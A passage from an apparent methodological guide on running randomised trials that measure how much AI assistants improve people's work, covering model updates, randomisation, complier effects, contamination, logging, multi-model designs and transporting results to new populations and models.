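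Continuing the trial after an update makes sense if the treatment is the product as sold, including its updates. A firm using the product would get the same updates, so an ordinary one does not make the trial less relevant. The organisers record the date of the update and keep enrolling participants, and the estimate becomes an average over the versions before and after it. Continuing is a bad choice if the question is about one release that is no longer available.

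Pausing the study makes sense when the provider is likely to fix a fault soon. Both arms must pause together. During the GPT-4o episode, pausing from the Friday to the following Wednesday would have meant losing a few days of sessions, after which the earlier version was back. But a pause does not always bring back the old treatment. When Fable 5 returned from its suspension, its filters had changed.

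If the old version is permanently unavailable but the organisers can still answer a useful question, they can close the current period and open a new one. They record the new AI configuration, rerun the test prompts to get a new baseline, and randomise new advisers to both arms. Reusing the comparison arm's earlier results instead would confound the effect of the new version with changes over time. Estimates from each period will be less precise because each has fewer people than the planned trial.

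The organisers should stop the study if the decision it was meant to inform depended on an old release that is no longer available, or if the new version could harm participants. They should still report the sessions they completed. A small trial of a known treatment may be more useful than a larger one whose treatment changed halfway through, although the small trial's estimate may be too imprecise to settle the decision.

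Dropping only the AI arm's results from days when the AI system had a fault would make the arms less comparable, just as dropping advisers who never open the assistant would. If the organisers exclude a day, they should exclude it for both arms, and only under a rule they set beforehand. A firm that will face such faults should also see the estimate with those days included.

### Enrolling both arms in time blocks

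Organisers can protect the comparison in advance by dividing the calendar into short blocks and randomising within each one, so that both arms have the same number of people in every block. With 400 advisers over ten weeks, each week would have 20 in the AI arm and 20 in the comparison arm. The overall uplift is the average of the ten weekly differences.

Suppose a tax deadline in week six leaves advisers in both arms tired and 10 percentage points less likely to pass. If 20 advisers from each arm take part that week, the drop affects both arms' pass rates equally and the difference between them stays the same. If 35 take part from the AI arm and 5 from the comparison arm, the deadline lowers the AI arm's overall pass rate by 1.75 points (35/200 × 10) and the comparison arm's by 0.25, so the raw difference between the arms understates the uplift by 1.5 points.

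If the assistant changes in week six, blocks still give each version a fair comparison, as enrolling advisers in pairs did, although they don't stop the treatment from changing. Blocks also help when the comparison arm's tools change, for example when a search engine starts adding AI summaries to its results mid-trial.

Tossing a coin for each adviser would balance the arms over time only on average. With 40 advisers a week, about a quarter of weeks would have a split of 24 to 16 or worse. Such splits can leave one arm with very few people during a short period that turns out to matter.

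If the AI system is updated partway through a block, shorter blocks mean that fewer sessions are in a block with mixed versions. With daily blocks, each update requires splitting at most one day's sessions by version. However, very small blocks make assignments easy to predict. If the organisers randomise advisers in pairs and the first gets the assistant, staff know that the second won't, and they might steer a keen recruit towards a different slot. To prevent this, someone outside the recruiting team should hold the list of assignments and reveal each one only after the adviser has enrolled.

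The arms should also work at the same times of day. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or the time of day, but its routing error varied from hour to hour. If the AI arm always worked in the morning and the comparison arm in the afternoon, a fault that lasted one morning could affect all of that day's AI sessions. Afternoon tiredness would also look like an effect of the assistant.

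## Recording what participants actually used

Even if the assistant stays the same throughout a trial, advisers with the same access to it can use it differently. One may never log in, another may ask two questions about pension rules, and a third may hand the whole client case to an agent and submit the result. The intention-to-treat effect averages over all of them. To estimate the effect of use, the organisers need to record who used what and make some further assumptions.

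### Degrees of use

| Degree of use | Evidence in the records | What the organisers can randomise |
|---|---|---|
| Having access | A licence in the adviser's name | Access |
| Opening the assistant | Her first prompt | A reminder, or a rule that everyone must send a prompt |
| Relying on it for part of the task | Passages from its replies in her answer | Which parts of the task allow AI |
| Delegating the task to an agent | The agent's steps and the file it produced | Whether the assistant has an agent mode |

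Organisers fully control only access. They can give a random half of the AI arm an agent mode, but each adviser still decides whether to delegate, so they would be estimating only the effect of having the mode. They can require everyone to send a prompt, but they can't make anyone rely on the reply. Reliance is also the hardest degree of use to record. A log may show that an adviser copied a paragraph, but not whether she checked it first or would have written much the same herself.

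### From the effect of access to the effect of use

Suppose 160 of the 200 advisers in the AI arm (80%) used the assistant at least once, and 10 of the 200 in the comparison arm (5%) used an AI assistant of their own. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) sorts participants into four types by whether they would take the treatment in each arm. The pass rates below are invented.

| Type | Uses AI if in the AI arm | Uses AI if in the comparison arm | Share | Pass rate in AI arm | Pass rate in comparison arm |
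|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | Yes | No | 75% | 50% | 34% |
| Always-taker | Yes | Yes | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Never-taker | No | No | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Defier | No | Yes | 0% | – | – |

The intention-to-treat effect (ITT) is the average of the effects of assignment on the four types, weighted by their shares:

ITT = π_c τ_c + π_a τ_a + π_n τ_n + π_d τ_d

Here π is a type's share, τ is the average effect of assignment on that type, and the subscripts follow the order of the types in the table. Four assumptions reduce the expression to a single term.

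1. Random assignment gives both arms the same mix of types, apart from chance.
2. There is no interference, so one adviser's result doesn't depend on another's assignment.
3. Assignment affects results only through use, which economists call the exclusion restriction. Always-takers use AI in both arms and never-takers in neither, so τ_a and τ_n are zero.
4. Nobody does the opposite of their assignment, so π_d is zero. This is the monotonicity assumption.

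What remains is ITT = π_c τ_c. The share of compliers is the difference in use between the arms, because the AI arm's users are compliers and always-takers and the comparison arm's users are only always-takers. This gives

τ_c = 12 / (0.80 − 0.05) = 12 / 0.75 = 16 points.

This is the complier average causal effect, the effect among participants who use an AI system if and only if they are assigned access. The calculation also requires some compliers, since otherwise it would divide by zero.

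The organisers can reach the same answer by counting. The 40 non-users in the AI arm are never-takers, and 24 of them passed. The 10 users in the comparison arm are always-takers, and 5 of them passed. In the AI arm, 80 of the 160 users passed. Subtracting 10 always-takers, 5 of whom passed, leaves 150 compliers, of whom 75 (50%) passed. In the comparison arm, 75 of the 190 non-users passed. Subtracting 40 never-takers, 24 of whom passed, leaves 150 compliers, of whom 51 (34%) passed. The organisers can calculate these averages even though nobody can tell which individual users are compliers.

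The 95% interval runs from about 3 to 29 points. Dividing by 0.75 scales the estimate and its interval by the same factor, so the evidence that AI helps is no stronger than before. A firm that hands out licences should still expect a gain of 12 points if its staff take them up at the same rate. The 16-point estimate is more useful to an adviser deciding whether to open the assistant, provided she resembles the compliers. *Nonparametric identification and efficient estimation of causal effects with instrumental variables* (2024) points out that the complier effect contains no information about always-takers or never-takers. The trial therefore can't show what the never-takers, a fifth of the advisers, would gain if the firm made them use the assistant.

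Kelly and colleagues recommend the intention-to-treat effect as the primary analysis and the complier effect as a sensitivity check. The order is sensible, but "sensitivity check" is misleading because the two analyses estimate different quantities, and their results would differ even if every assumption held.

### When the assumptions fail

Defiers would bias the estimate only slightly in the invented trial. Suppose all ten users in the comparison arm were defiers, who used a chatbot because they were annoyed at losing the draw but would have ignored a licence. The complier effect would still be 16 points if defiers gained as much from AI as compliers, and 17.5 points if defiers gained 40 points. If the organisers can keep all AI out of the comparison arm, it can't contain any defiers or always-takers.

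The exclusion restriction is much easier to violate, and the definition of "use" can violate it. Kelly and colleagues suggest defining compliance operationally, for example as using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. Suppose the organisers count 60 of the AI arm's 160 users as non-users because they sent fewer than five prompts. Recorded use falls to 50%, and the complier effect rises to 12 / 0.45, or nearly 27 points. But if two good answers helped some of those 60 to pass, access improved the results of recorded non-users, and the calculation includes their gains in the effect for heavier users. The safest threshold for use is the lowest at which AI could have affected the result, usually the first prompt. The estimated effect is then an average over light and heavy use.

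The restriction can also fail if the comparison arm uses a different AI system. An always-taker might use her own chatbot in the comparison arm but the firm's better assistant in the treatment arm, so assignment changes her result even though she is recorded as using AI in both. With 5% always-takers, the error is small. If 40% of the comparison arm used their own chatbots and another 40% of participants were compliers, the formula would give an effect of 12 / 0.40 = 30 points. But if always-takers did 10 points better with the studied assistant than with their own chatbots, they would account for 0.40 × 10 = 4 of the 12 points, and the effect on compliers would be 8 / 0.40 = 20 points.

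A better approach is to count only use of the studied assistant. In the original example, nobody in the comparison arm had it, so the effect is 12 / 0.80 = 15 points. This is the gain from the studied assistant over whatever its users would otherwise have used, including their own chatbots.

Reassurance from access alone is harder to remove. An adviser may work more calmly because she knows she could ask for help, even if she never does. If this adds 3 points to the pass rate of everyone in the AI arm, using the AI accounts for only 9 of the 12 points, and its effect on compliers is 9 / 0.75 = 12 points instead of 16. Disappointment in the comparison arm would also inflate the estimate. *Semiparametric Inference of the Complier Average Causal Effect with Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (2014) describes the exclusion restriction as reasonable in double-blind drug trials, where patients don't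 know their assignment. *Multiply robust estimation of causal effects under principal ignorability* (2020) describes it as sometimes implausible in open-label trials, and every trial of access to a chatbot is open-label.

Organisers who doubt one of these assumptions can report a range of possible effects. Kédagni, Wu and Cui (2024), in *Robust Identification in Randomized Experiments with Noncompliance*, derive some bounds on causal effects that hold without monotonicity and others that hold without the exclusion restriction.

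### Three field experiments with a coding assistant

Low take-up makes these problems worse, as experiments with GitHub Copilot illustrate. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025), Cui, Demirer and colleagues analyse three experiments in which companies randomised software developers' access to Copilot, which at the time suggested code as they typed. The companies ran the experiments to inform their own decisions, and nobody preregistered them. Two of the six researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

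| | Microsoft | Accenture | Anonymous manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | September 2022 to April 2023 | July to December 2023 | September to October 2023 |
| Developers analysed | 1,521 | 316 | 3,030 |
| Offer of access | Email to about half | Email, training and managers' encouragement for 61% | Invitations to everyone, on random dates |
| Take-up before the comparison arm got access | 8.5% after two weeks, 44% by the end | 62% by the end | Not comparable |
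| Effect of assignment on weekly pull requests | +4% (standard error 4) | +9% (10) | Not reported |
| Effect of adopting Copilot | +27% (13) | +18% (19) | +54% (43) |

Cui and colleagues averaged the three adoption effects, giving more weight to the more precise estimates, and found a 26% increase in pull requests, which are pieces of finished code that developers submit for review. The standard error was 10.3, which gives a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%. The journal version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports the same figure. For Microsoft and Accenture together, the effect of assignment was 4.7%, with an interval from about −2% to 12%. A manager who handed out licences would therefore have seen a gain well below 26% in the first few months.

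Partial take-up accounts for only part of that gap. The 26% estimate also includes the manufacturer and later weeks, and gives more weight to periods when adoption differed most between the arms. Over the same weeks and companies as the 4.7%, the adoption effect was 20%, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. Cui and colleagues also caution managers against forecasting from early take-up. By January 2024, 76% of the developers Microsoft had originally offered access to Copilot had adopted it.

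Most of Microsoft's adopters signed up only after two reminders in February 2023. The average gap in adoption between the assigned groups was only about 18 percentage points, calculated by dividing the estimated effect of assignment by the matching estimate for adoption (3.91 / 22.19). Estimating Copilot's effect involves dividing by this gap, which multiplies any direct effect of the offer by nearly six. The invitation described Copilot as a tool that enhances productivity. If reading it had raised the output of everyone invited by 1%, whether or not they signed up, the estimated effect of Copilot would have been almost 6 percentage points too high. Accenture had higher take-up, but its training sessions and managers' encouragement could also have affected work directly.

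Cui and colleagues counted a developer as an adopter from her first use of Copilot, even if she later stopped using it. They lacked detailed usage data for the early months at Microsoft, so they counted registration instead. These rules avoid treating light users as non-users, but the estimate includes people who tried Copilot once or perhaps only signed up for it.

Accenture abandoned an earlier experiment after laying off 42% of the participants, and Microsoft had no data on Copilot use in the comparison arm until October 2023. Cui and colleagues assumed that nobody in that arm had used Copilot before then and estimated a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Unrecorded use in the comparison arm makes the gap in take-up look too large, which pulls the estimated effect of adoption towards zero. Including this experiment lowers the average estimated effect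 from 26% to 21%.

### Heavy and light users

Without these assumptions, simply comparing users with non-users inside the AI arm can give the wrong answer. In the invented trial, the assistant raised the compliers' pass rate by 16 points, yet 50% of the users passed and 60% of the non-users. The assistant appears to do harm in this comparison because the non-users were better advisers, who would have passed at the same rate in either arm.

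Comparing heavy users with light users has the same flaw. A struggling adviser may send many prompts because she is lost, which makes heavy use look worse than it is. A diligent adviser may send many because she checks everything, which makes heavy use look better than it is. Cui and colleagues also compared the change in developers' output after they adopted Copilot with the change in other developers' output over the same period. This gave an increase of 8% at Microsoft and 53% at Accenture, whereas random assignment gave 27% and 18%. Chance could explain either gap, but this kind of comparison can err in either direction.

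Bornkamp, Rufibach and colleagues (2021), in *Principal Stratum Strategy*, describe such comparisons as "breaking the randomization" because they select people by behaviour that the treatment influenced. A principal stratum is instead a group defined by how its members would behave under each assignment. Random assignment can't change which stratum a person belongs to, so comparing the two arms within a stratum gives a causal effect. Compliers are one such stratum, and advisers who would use the assistant heavily if given it are another.

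No record shows which advisers in the comparison arm would have been heavy users, because none of them had the assistant. Suppose the AI arm had 100 heavy users and 46 of them passed. Their 100 counterparts in the comparison arm could account for none of that arm's 80 passes or for all of them. From the data alone, the effect on heavy users' pass rate could be anywhere from −34 to +46 percentage points, even without chance variation.

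Assumptions can narrow this range. Principal ignorability is the assumption that characteristics measured before the draw account for any difference in expected results between the types. The organisers could then use proficiency test scores to predict who in the comparison arm would have been a heavy user. Under the same assumption, they could estimate the effect of assignment on never-takers, which should be zero if the exclusion restriction holds. Bornkamp and colleagues stress that most such assumptions cannot be verified, and they call for sensitivity analyses.

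Even a correct estimate for heavy users would not show what light users would gain from using the assistant more. To learn that, the organisers have to randomise something that changes the amount of use, such as a cap of 10 or 40 messages.

### Contamination and spillover

Contamination is easier in a trial of AI than in most drug trials, because anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. Paskov and colleagues note that rewards for good performance, which make a study more realistic, also give the comparison arm a reason to cheat. If AI helps, contamination makes the measured uplift too small. For every 10% of the comparison arm who secretly use a chatbot and gain 16 points from it, the measured uplift falls by 1.6 points.

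The usual countermeasures, such as the biology trial's firewalls and study laptops, introduce biases of their own. The last column is based on the assumption that AI helps.

| Measure | Weakness | Direction of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking AI sites on the network | Phones can use mobile data, and the block may also catch useful pages without AI | Uplift too low if people get round it, too high if it removes ordinary tools |
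| Study devices | People can still use their own, and an unfamiliar laptop slows work | Too low if people use their own, too high if only the comparison arm gets slow laptops |
| Screen recording | It misses other devices, and advisers may use AI less when someone is watching | Too low |
| Logs of the studied assistant | They contain nothing about other chatbots | None in the uplift, but the complier effect is too low if other chatbots count as use |
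| A period for admitting violations without penalty | Some people will still hide them | The same as for incomplete logs |

An admission period works best if the organisers announce it only after the work is finished and promise that pay won't change. Announcing it earlier could encourage people to break the rules. The organisers should keep everyone in the main analysis and use the admissions to estimate how common AI use was. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest removing people who admit violations or whom monitoring catches, but this could distort the uplift in either direction. Suppose 40 keen advisers in the comparison arm used a chatbot and 28 of them passed. Removing them lowers the arm's pass rate from 40% to 32.5% (52 of 160) and raises the uplift from 12 points to 19.5, because equally keen advisers remain in the AI arm. If the rule-breakers were weak advisers, removing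 them could make the uplift too small.

Spillover occurs when AI affects people indirectly, for instance when a licensed adviser tells a colleague in the comparison arm what the assistant suggested. The colleague's result improves, but she counts as a non-user, so the study underestimates both the uplift and the complier effect. If the licensed adviser also loses working time by helping, the measured uplift falls further. Sharing prompts within the AI arm has the opposite effect, since people may gain more than they would alone.

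Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees would separate the arms by scheduling them at different times, but this confounds access to AI with time. Putting the arms in separate rooms at the same hours avoids that problem. In long trials, randomising whole offices also limits spillover between arms.

### What the logs should contain

If the supplier updates the assistant at noon, the organisers need logs that show which release answered each question that day.

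| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Participant number, arm, and session times in one time zone | Who was working when something changed |
| Model identifier returned with each reply, settings, and any switch to another model | Which model answered |
| Version numbers for the system prompt, tools, document library and interface | The rest of the AI configuration |
| Prompts, replies, refusals and error messages | Light use, faults and changes in safeguards |
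| Searches, retrieved pages, and an agent's actions and the user's approvals | How much the adviser delegated |
| Uploads and text copied into the answer | Reliance on the assistant |
| Other AI use, from recordings or admissions | Contamination |

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of models on chemical and biological tasks. The standard covers the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing and the methods used to elicit performance. A trial needs to record the first two for every session, because a single entry for the whole study would hide a model update or a changed filter. If a chat product doesn't show its model version, the organisers can compare session times with the provider's notices and the results of their own test prompts.

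Kelly and colleagues recommend giving each participant a unique number at enrolment and testing in a pilot whether it correctly links test scores, logs and results. They also recommend monitoring use during the trial. A sudden drop in logins might reveal a broken licence in time to fix it. Even good logs will not include tasks that never entered the trial, such as those that developers withheld from METR's study.

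Detailed logs can expose private information. A prompt about a real client may contain a name, an income and a medical condition, and removing the adviser's name does not protect the client. In the invented trial, the organisers can use a fictional client. In a study of everyday work, they could keep the times, model identifiers and message counts for everyone, but store the full text only where they need it for the analysis, and only for a fixed period. They should keep the list that links participant numbers to names separately and limit screen recording to the study task.

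Kelly and colleagues call for consent that covers the logging of interactions and lets people agree to some uses of their data and refuse others. The organisers should ask every participant for this consent before the draw. If they asked only the AI arm afterwards, refusals would leave gaps only in that arm. The organisers should also promise that employers won't see individual logs, because an adviser who expects her manager to read her questions may ask fewer of them, and the trial would then underestimate what the assistant adds in ordinary work.

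## Testing several versions and applying results to new ones

A session log records which version of the assistant an adviser used, but not how she would have done with another. Organisers can estimate the average difference in performance between versions by randomly assigning advisers to them within the AI arm. This requires more participants and covers only versions that exist when the trial runs, although firms and regulators often want to know about the next version.

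### Multi-arm trials

A multi-arm trial compares several treatments with one comparison arm. If the organisers of the invented trial divide their 400 advisers equally among three assistants and a comparison arm, each arm has 100 people. The standard error of each uplift rises from 4.9 points to 7.0, so a 12-point uplift has a 95% interval from about −2 to 26 points. Keeping the standard error at 4.9 would take 200 advisers in every arm, or 800 in all, which is still fewer than the 1,200 needed for three separate trials.

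If randomisation happens to put weak advisers in the shared comparison arm, all three assistants will look better than they are. Comparisons between the assistants avoid this problem because they don't involve that arm. Organisers can also hide which model participants are using, whereas they can't hide whether participants have a chatbot at all. If two models are offered through the same plain chat page, participants should expect roughly the same from each.

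### Factorial designs

When versions differ in separate components, a factorial design lets each adviser contribute to more than one comparison. In a two-by-two design, the organisers randomise two components at once, such as the model and the document library, and assign a quarter of the sample to each combination. Here is a variant of the invented trial with 100 advisers in each combination and new pass rates.

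| Invented pass rates | Without library | With library |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 44% | 50% |
| Newer model | 50% | 68% |

The library adds 6 points with the older model and 18 with the newer one. The library's main effect is the average of the two, 12 points. The interaction is the difference between them, also 12 points.

The trial estimates these two quantities with very different precision. Let σ² be the variance of one adviser's result and N the number of advisers, so that each cell's average has a variance of σ²/(N/4) = 4σ²/N. The main effect gives each of the four cell averages a weight of plus or minus ½, and the interaction gives each a weight of plus or minus 1. Weights enter the variance squared:

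variance of the main effect = 4 × (½)² × 4σ²/N = 4σ²/N

variance of the interaction = 4 × 1² × 4σ²/N = 16σ²/N

The interaction's standard error is therefore twice as large, at 9.8 points compared with 4.9. The 95% interval is about 2 to 22 points for the main effect and −7 to 31 for the interaction. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the main effect would take four times as many people. For an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point effect at the 5% level, the organisers would need about 530 advisers for a main effect and about 2,100 for an interaction. They would need 8,400 for a 6-point interaction, which is more typical of what one might hope to find. Some textbooks halve the interaction so that its standard error matches the main effect's, but this also halves the 12-point gap to 6 points, so the required sample stays the same. Kelly and colleagues would also lower the significance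 threshold for novel causal claims from 5% to 0.5%, which would raise these sample sizes by about 70%.

A factorial trial is efficient for someone who only needs main effects. With 400 advisers, it estimates the effects of the library and of the newer model with a standard error of 4.9 points each. A three-arm trial of the same size, comparing the basic assistant, the same assistant with the library, and the same assistant with the newer model, would have a standard error of about 6 points for each effect. But the library's main effect is an average over both models. A firm that will buy the newer model needs the library's effect with that model, which is the 18 points in its row of the table and is estimated from only 200 advisers.

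Each additional component doubles the number of combinations. Five components give 32 AI configurations, which the organisers would have to set up, check and keep constant. To measure uplift, they would also need a separate group without an assistant, because participants can't have the library without the assistant.

### Thirteen models of different sizes

Researchers who test many models can fit a trend across them instead of comparing them in pairs. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has done this in two experiments by relating people's results to each model's training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it.

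For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text without help and then five more, either alone or with one of 13 models. Three experienced translators graded each text, and good grades earned a bonus. In a later paper with the same title, Merali (2025) applied the design to over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, who did tasks such as revising a financial report or analysing a product test. According to Merali's online summary, *Scaling laws for economic impacts*, the models ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-5.

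| | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 10 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Any model compared with none | 31% less time | 81% higher base earnings per minute |
| Ten times the compute: time | 12.3% less (p = 0.001) | About 6% less (p ≈ 0.31) |
| Ten times the compute: grade out of 7 | 0.25 higher (p < 0.001) | No detectable change (p ≈ 0.85), on tasks without outside tools |

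The estimate for time in the later experiment comes from the regression

log T = a + b·log₁₀C,

where T is the time taken and C the training compute. The published b is −0.0608, and e^−0.0608 ≈ 0.94, hence 6% less time for each tenfold increase. The p-value implies a 95% interval from roughly 16% less time to 6% more, so the experiment doesn't establish an effect of compute on its own.

Merali found a clearer relationship with release date. Each year of progress was associated with about 8% less time (p ≈ 0.04). The paper attributes 56% of that gain to compute and the rest to better algorithms, but the interval is so wide that compute could account for all of the yearly gain or none of it. A reader of the online summary also pointed out that compute and algorithms improved over the same years, so a regression on compute alone attributes some of the gain from algorithms to compute.

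The 8% may also overstate progress between models. Merali measures release dates in months since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and gives people without AI a value of zero, as if they had a model from that month. Unless the regression separates people with and without AI in some other way, part of the slope is the gain from having any model at all.

The most surprising finding is that people working with the models earned an average grade of about 4.3, whichever model they had. When the models did the tasks alone, each tenfold increase in compute raised the grade by about half a point, and the best models scored above 6. People improved on the weak models' work but apparently made the strong models' work worse, even though a grade of 5 or more doubled their earnings. Readers of the summary asked for error bars and suspected that the lack of a trend in assisted grades depended on one or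 two unusual models. The translators' grades did rise with compute, so any ceiling on assisted quality applies to some tasks at most.

The trend gives a better forecast for a fourteenth model of similar size and date than a trial of one model could. But the forecast is an average, and a particular model may perform well above or below it. Splitting people among so many models also leaves few with each. Merali's May 2025 registration of a similar experiment, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, planned for 16 models and 750 tasks, or about 47 tasks per model. With 47 pass-or-fail results for each of two models, the standard error of the difference in pass rates would be about 10 percentage points.

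### Three models and the general public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, used fewer models and larger arms. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios about a health problem at home. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a comparison arm, where they could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly web search. Participants with a model didn't know which it was. Each arm produced 600 responses.

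The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants with a model named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of their final answers, whichever model they had. The comparison arm had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. Every group with a model chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, and none differed detectably from the comparison arm.

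Much of the loss happened when participants described symptoms to the model and when they used its suggestions. They often left out symptoms, and in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. When a model suggested a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their answer. Models mentioned 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only about a third were right, so participants had to choose among them without knowing which to trust.

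Three models from three companies showed the same failure, so it is unlikely to be specific to one product. The trial also shows that a model's score when tested alone can be a poor guide to how well its users do. GPT-4o alone beat Llama 3 by 16 points on the level of care. With 600 responses per arm, a gap of that size between their users would have been obvious, but the published tests imply that users of both models were within about two points of the comparison arm.

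Results differ on other tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%, and on several tests the assisted novices scored close to or above the models alone. On one long-form virology test, the assisted novices did no better than novices with only the internet. Bean and colleagues' result therefore generalises much better across the three models they tested than across tasks.

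### Reweighting for different people

Trials often recruit people unlike those who will use the result. Epidemiologists have a method for this called transport. Researchers estimate the effect separately for each kind of person in the study, then average those effects using the mix of people in the target population. Scelo, Zugna and colleagues (2024), in *Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting*, set out the formula. In simpler notation, it is

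average uplift in the target population = Σ_z τ(z) × w(z).

Here z is a type of person, defined by the characteristics that change the effect, and w(z) is that type's share of the target population. The uplift for each type, τ(z), comes from comparing the two arms among study participants of that type:

τ(z) = E[Y | A = 1, Z = z] − E[Y | A = 0, Z = z],

where A is the arm and Z the participant's type.

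Suppose a test before the draw divides the invented trial's 400 advisers into a proficient half, with an uplift of 18 points, and a less proficient half, with an uplift of 6. The trial's average is 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 6 = 12 points. At a firm where only one adviser in five is proficient, the average is

0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 6 = 8.4 points.

The new estimate is also less precise, because it relies heavily on the 200 less proficient advisers. Its standard error is 5.7 points, and its 95% interval runs from about −3 to 20. Because that interval includes zero, the trial can't establish an average benefit for this firm, although it found a clear one for its own participants.

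The calculation needs a sound comparison within the trial, which randomisation provides, and four further assumptions.

| Assumption | In the invented trial | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Exchangeability | Equally proficient advisers gain the same at the firm as in the trial | The firm's cases are harder, or its advisers have less time |
| Positivity | The trial included every kind of adviser the firm has | The organisers screened out beginners |
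| No interference | One adviser's access doesn't affect another's result | The firm's advisers share prompts |
| Same version of the treatment | The firm gets the assistant the trial tested | The supplier has replaced the model |

Researchers can check positivity by comparing the two groups' characteristics. They can't test the other three assumptions from the trial's data, but they can calculate how much the answer would change if one failed.

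The method has rarely been used on practical questions. Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues (2025), in *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, found 64 studies that had used it by December 2024. Only 20 addressed a practical question, on subjects such as blood pressure, cancer treatment and housing vouchers, and the rest mainly developed methods. Nine of the 20 had full data on treatment and outcomes in the target population, enough to compare a transported estimate with what happened there.

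### A model missing from the data

Reweighting corrects for differences between people, not between treatments. Scelo and colleagues state that current methods cover only variation in the characteristics of the people studied. For a new model m′, the firm needs

Σ_z τ(z, m′) × w(z),

where τ(z, m′) is the uplift from the new model among advisers of type z. The trial measured τ(z, m) for the old model m. In one possible world the new model adds 30 points for everybody, and in another it adds nothing. The old trial would have produced exactly the same data in both worlds, so no choice of weights can tell them apart.

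If the alternative to the assistant hasn't changed, 38.8% of the firm's advisers would pass without the assistant (0.2 × 42 + 0.8 × 38, using pass rates of 42% and 38% for the two groups). The pass rate with the new model must be between 0% and 100%, so the model's uplift must be between −38.8 and 61.2 percentage points. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about how the models are related.

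Merali made such an assumption explicit in the translation paper. An earlier study had found that an older language model made call-centre workers 14% more productive. From the translators' results, Merali estimated that a model the size of the older one provided 54.9% of the gain from the largest model in the experiment. If this proportion held for every task, the largest model would have made the call-centre workers 14 / 0.549 ≈ 25.5% more productive.

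The later experiment gives some reason to doubt that the proportion is the same everywhere. Having any model made a larger difference to the consultants, analysts and managers than to the translators. Extra compute seemed to make a smaller difference to them than to the translators, but that estimate is very imprecise.

#### Assuming that a newer model helps at least as much

Bean and colleagues call their results a "lower bound on performance" because newer models are likely to score higher on medical benchmarks. They add that it is unclear whether those gains would benefit users. This doubt undermines the bound, because it holds for users' results only if users do at least as well with newer models, and benchmark scores cannot establish that they would.

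The assumption is reasonable for what a model could contribute to a skilled user, but much weaker for a particular product, because a new release can bring stricter filters, flattery or a usage limit along with a better model. Uplift can also fall while the assistant improves, if web search or free chatbots improve faster. Even when the assumption holds, the interval that carries over to the firm above starts at −3 points, so it would be wrong to promise at least 8.4.

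#### Assuming that benchmark gains predict uplift gains

The new model's higher score on a tax test may be a poor basis for raising a firm's forecast. Bean and colleagues compared models' scores on 236 medical licensing exam questions, matched to the study's scenarios, with the results of people using the same models. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

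In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) turned 396 questions from a standard benchmark into conversations between people and two models. They too found that a model's accuracy when it answered alone did not predict its accuracy with a user, even on the same questions.

Merali's translators, by contrast, became both faster and better as compute increased. A benchmark may well predict uplift on tasks where people can use the model's output almost unchanged. Researchers have to establish this for each task, using several models and real users, before they rely on it.

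#### Assuming that a small bridging trial suffices

A bridging trial randomly assigns people to the old model or the new one, so that researchers can apply the old result to the new model. Drug regulators use the term for a study that helps extend trial results from one region to another.

Suppose 100 advisers take part, 50 with each model, and 52% pass with the old model and 58% with the new one. Adding the 6-point gain to the original 12-point uplift gives 18 points. But the gain has a standard error of 9.9 points, and the sum has one of

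√(4.9² + 9.9²) ≈ 11 points,

so the 95% interval runs from about −4 to 40. If the organisers had given 50 advisers the new model and 50 no assistant, the standard error would have been 9.8. A direct trial of the same size is therefore slightly more precise than a bridging trial. It also doesn't require the old 12-point uplift to be still correct, or the old model to be still available.

The firm may only want reassurance that the new model isn't much worse. If the two models are in fact equal, the organisers would need about 3,100 advisers to have an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of 5 points or more. They would need about 780 to rule out a drop of 10 points or more, but a 10-point drop would wipe out most of the original uplift.

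Bridging trials can be smaller if each adviser works on one case with each model. If ρ is the correlation between an adviser's two results, the variance of the estimated difference between models falls from 4σ²/N to 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N. When ρ is 0.5, the variance falls to a quarter, so 780 advisers could give the same precision as 3,100 who each use only one model. Lessons may still carry over from one case to the next, but this is less of a problem than in a trial that alternates AI with no AI, because advisers practise with an assistant both times. A bridging trial also suits people who refuse to work without AI, as many of METR's developers did.

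Suppliers could make such comparisons much cheaper by choosing at random which firms get a new model first, so that researchers could compare early and late firms. Companies often release products in phases anyway because they can't give them to everyone at once, according to one researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues. Results from a release by region or price plan would be harder to interpret, since large customers may get the model first and also differ from other customers in other ways.

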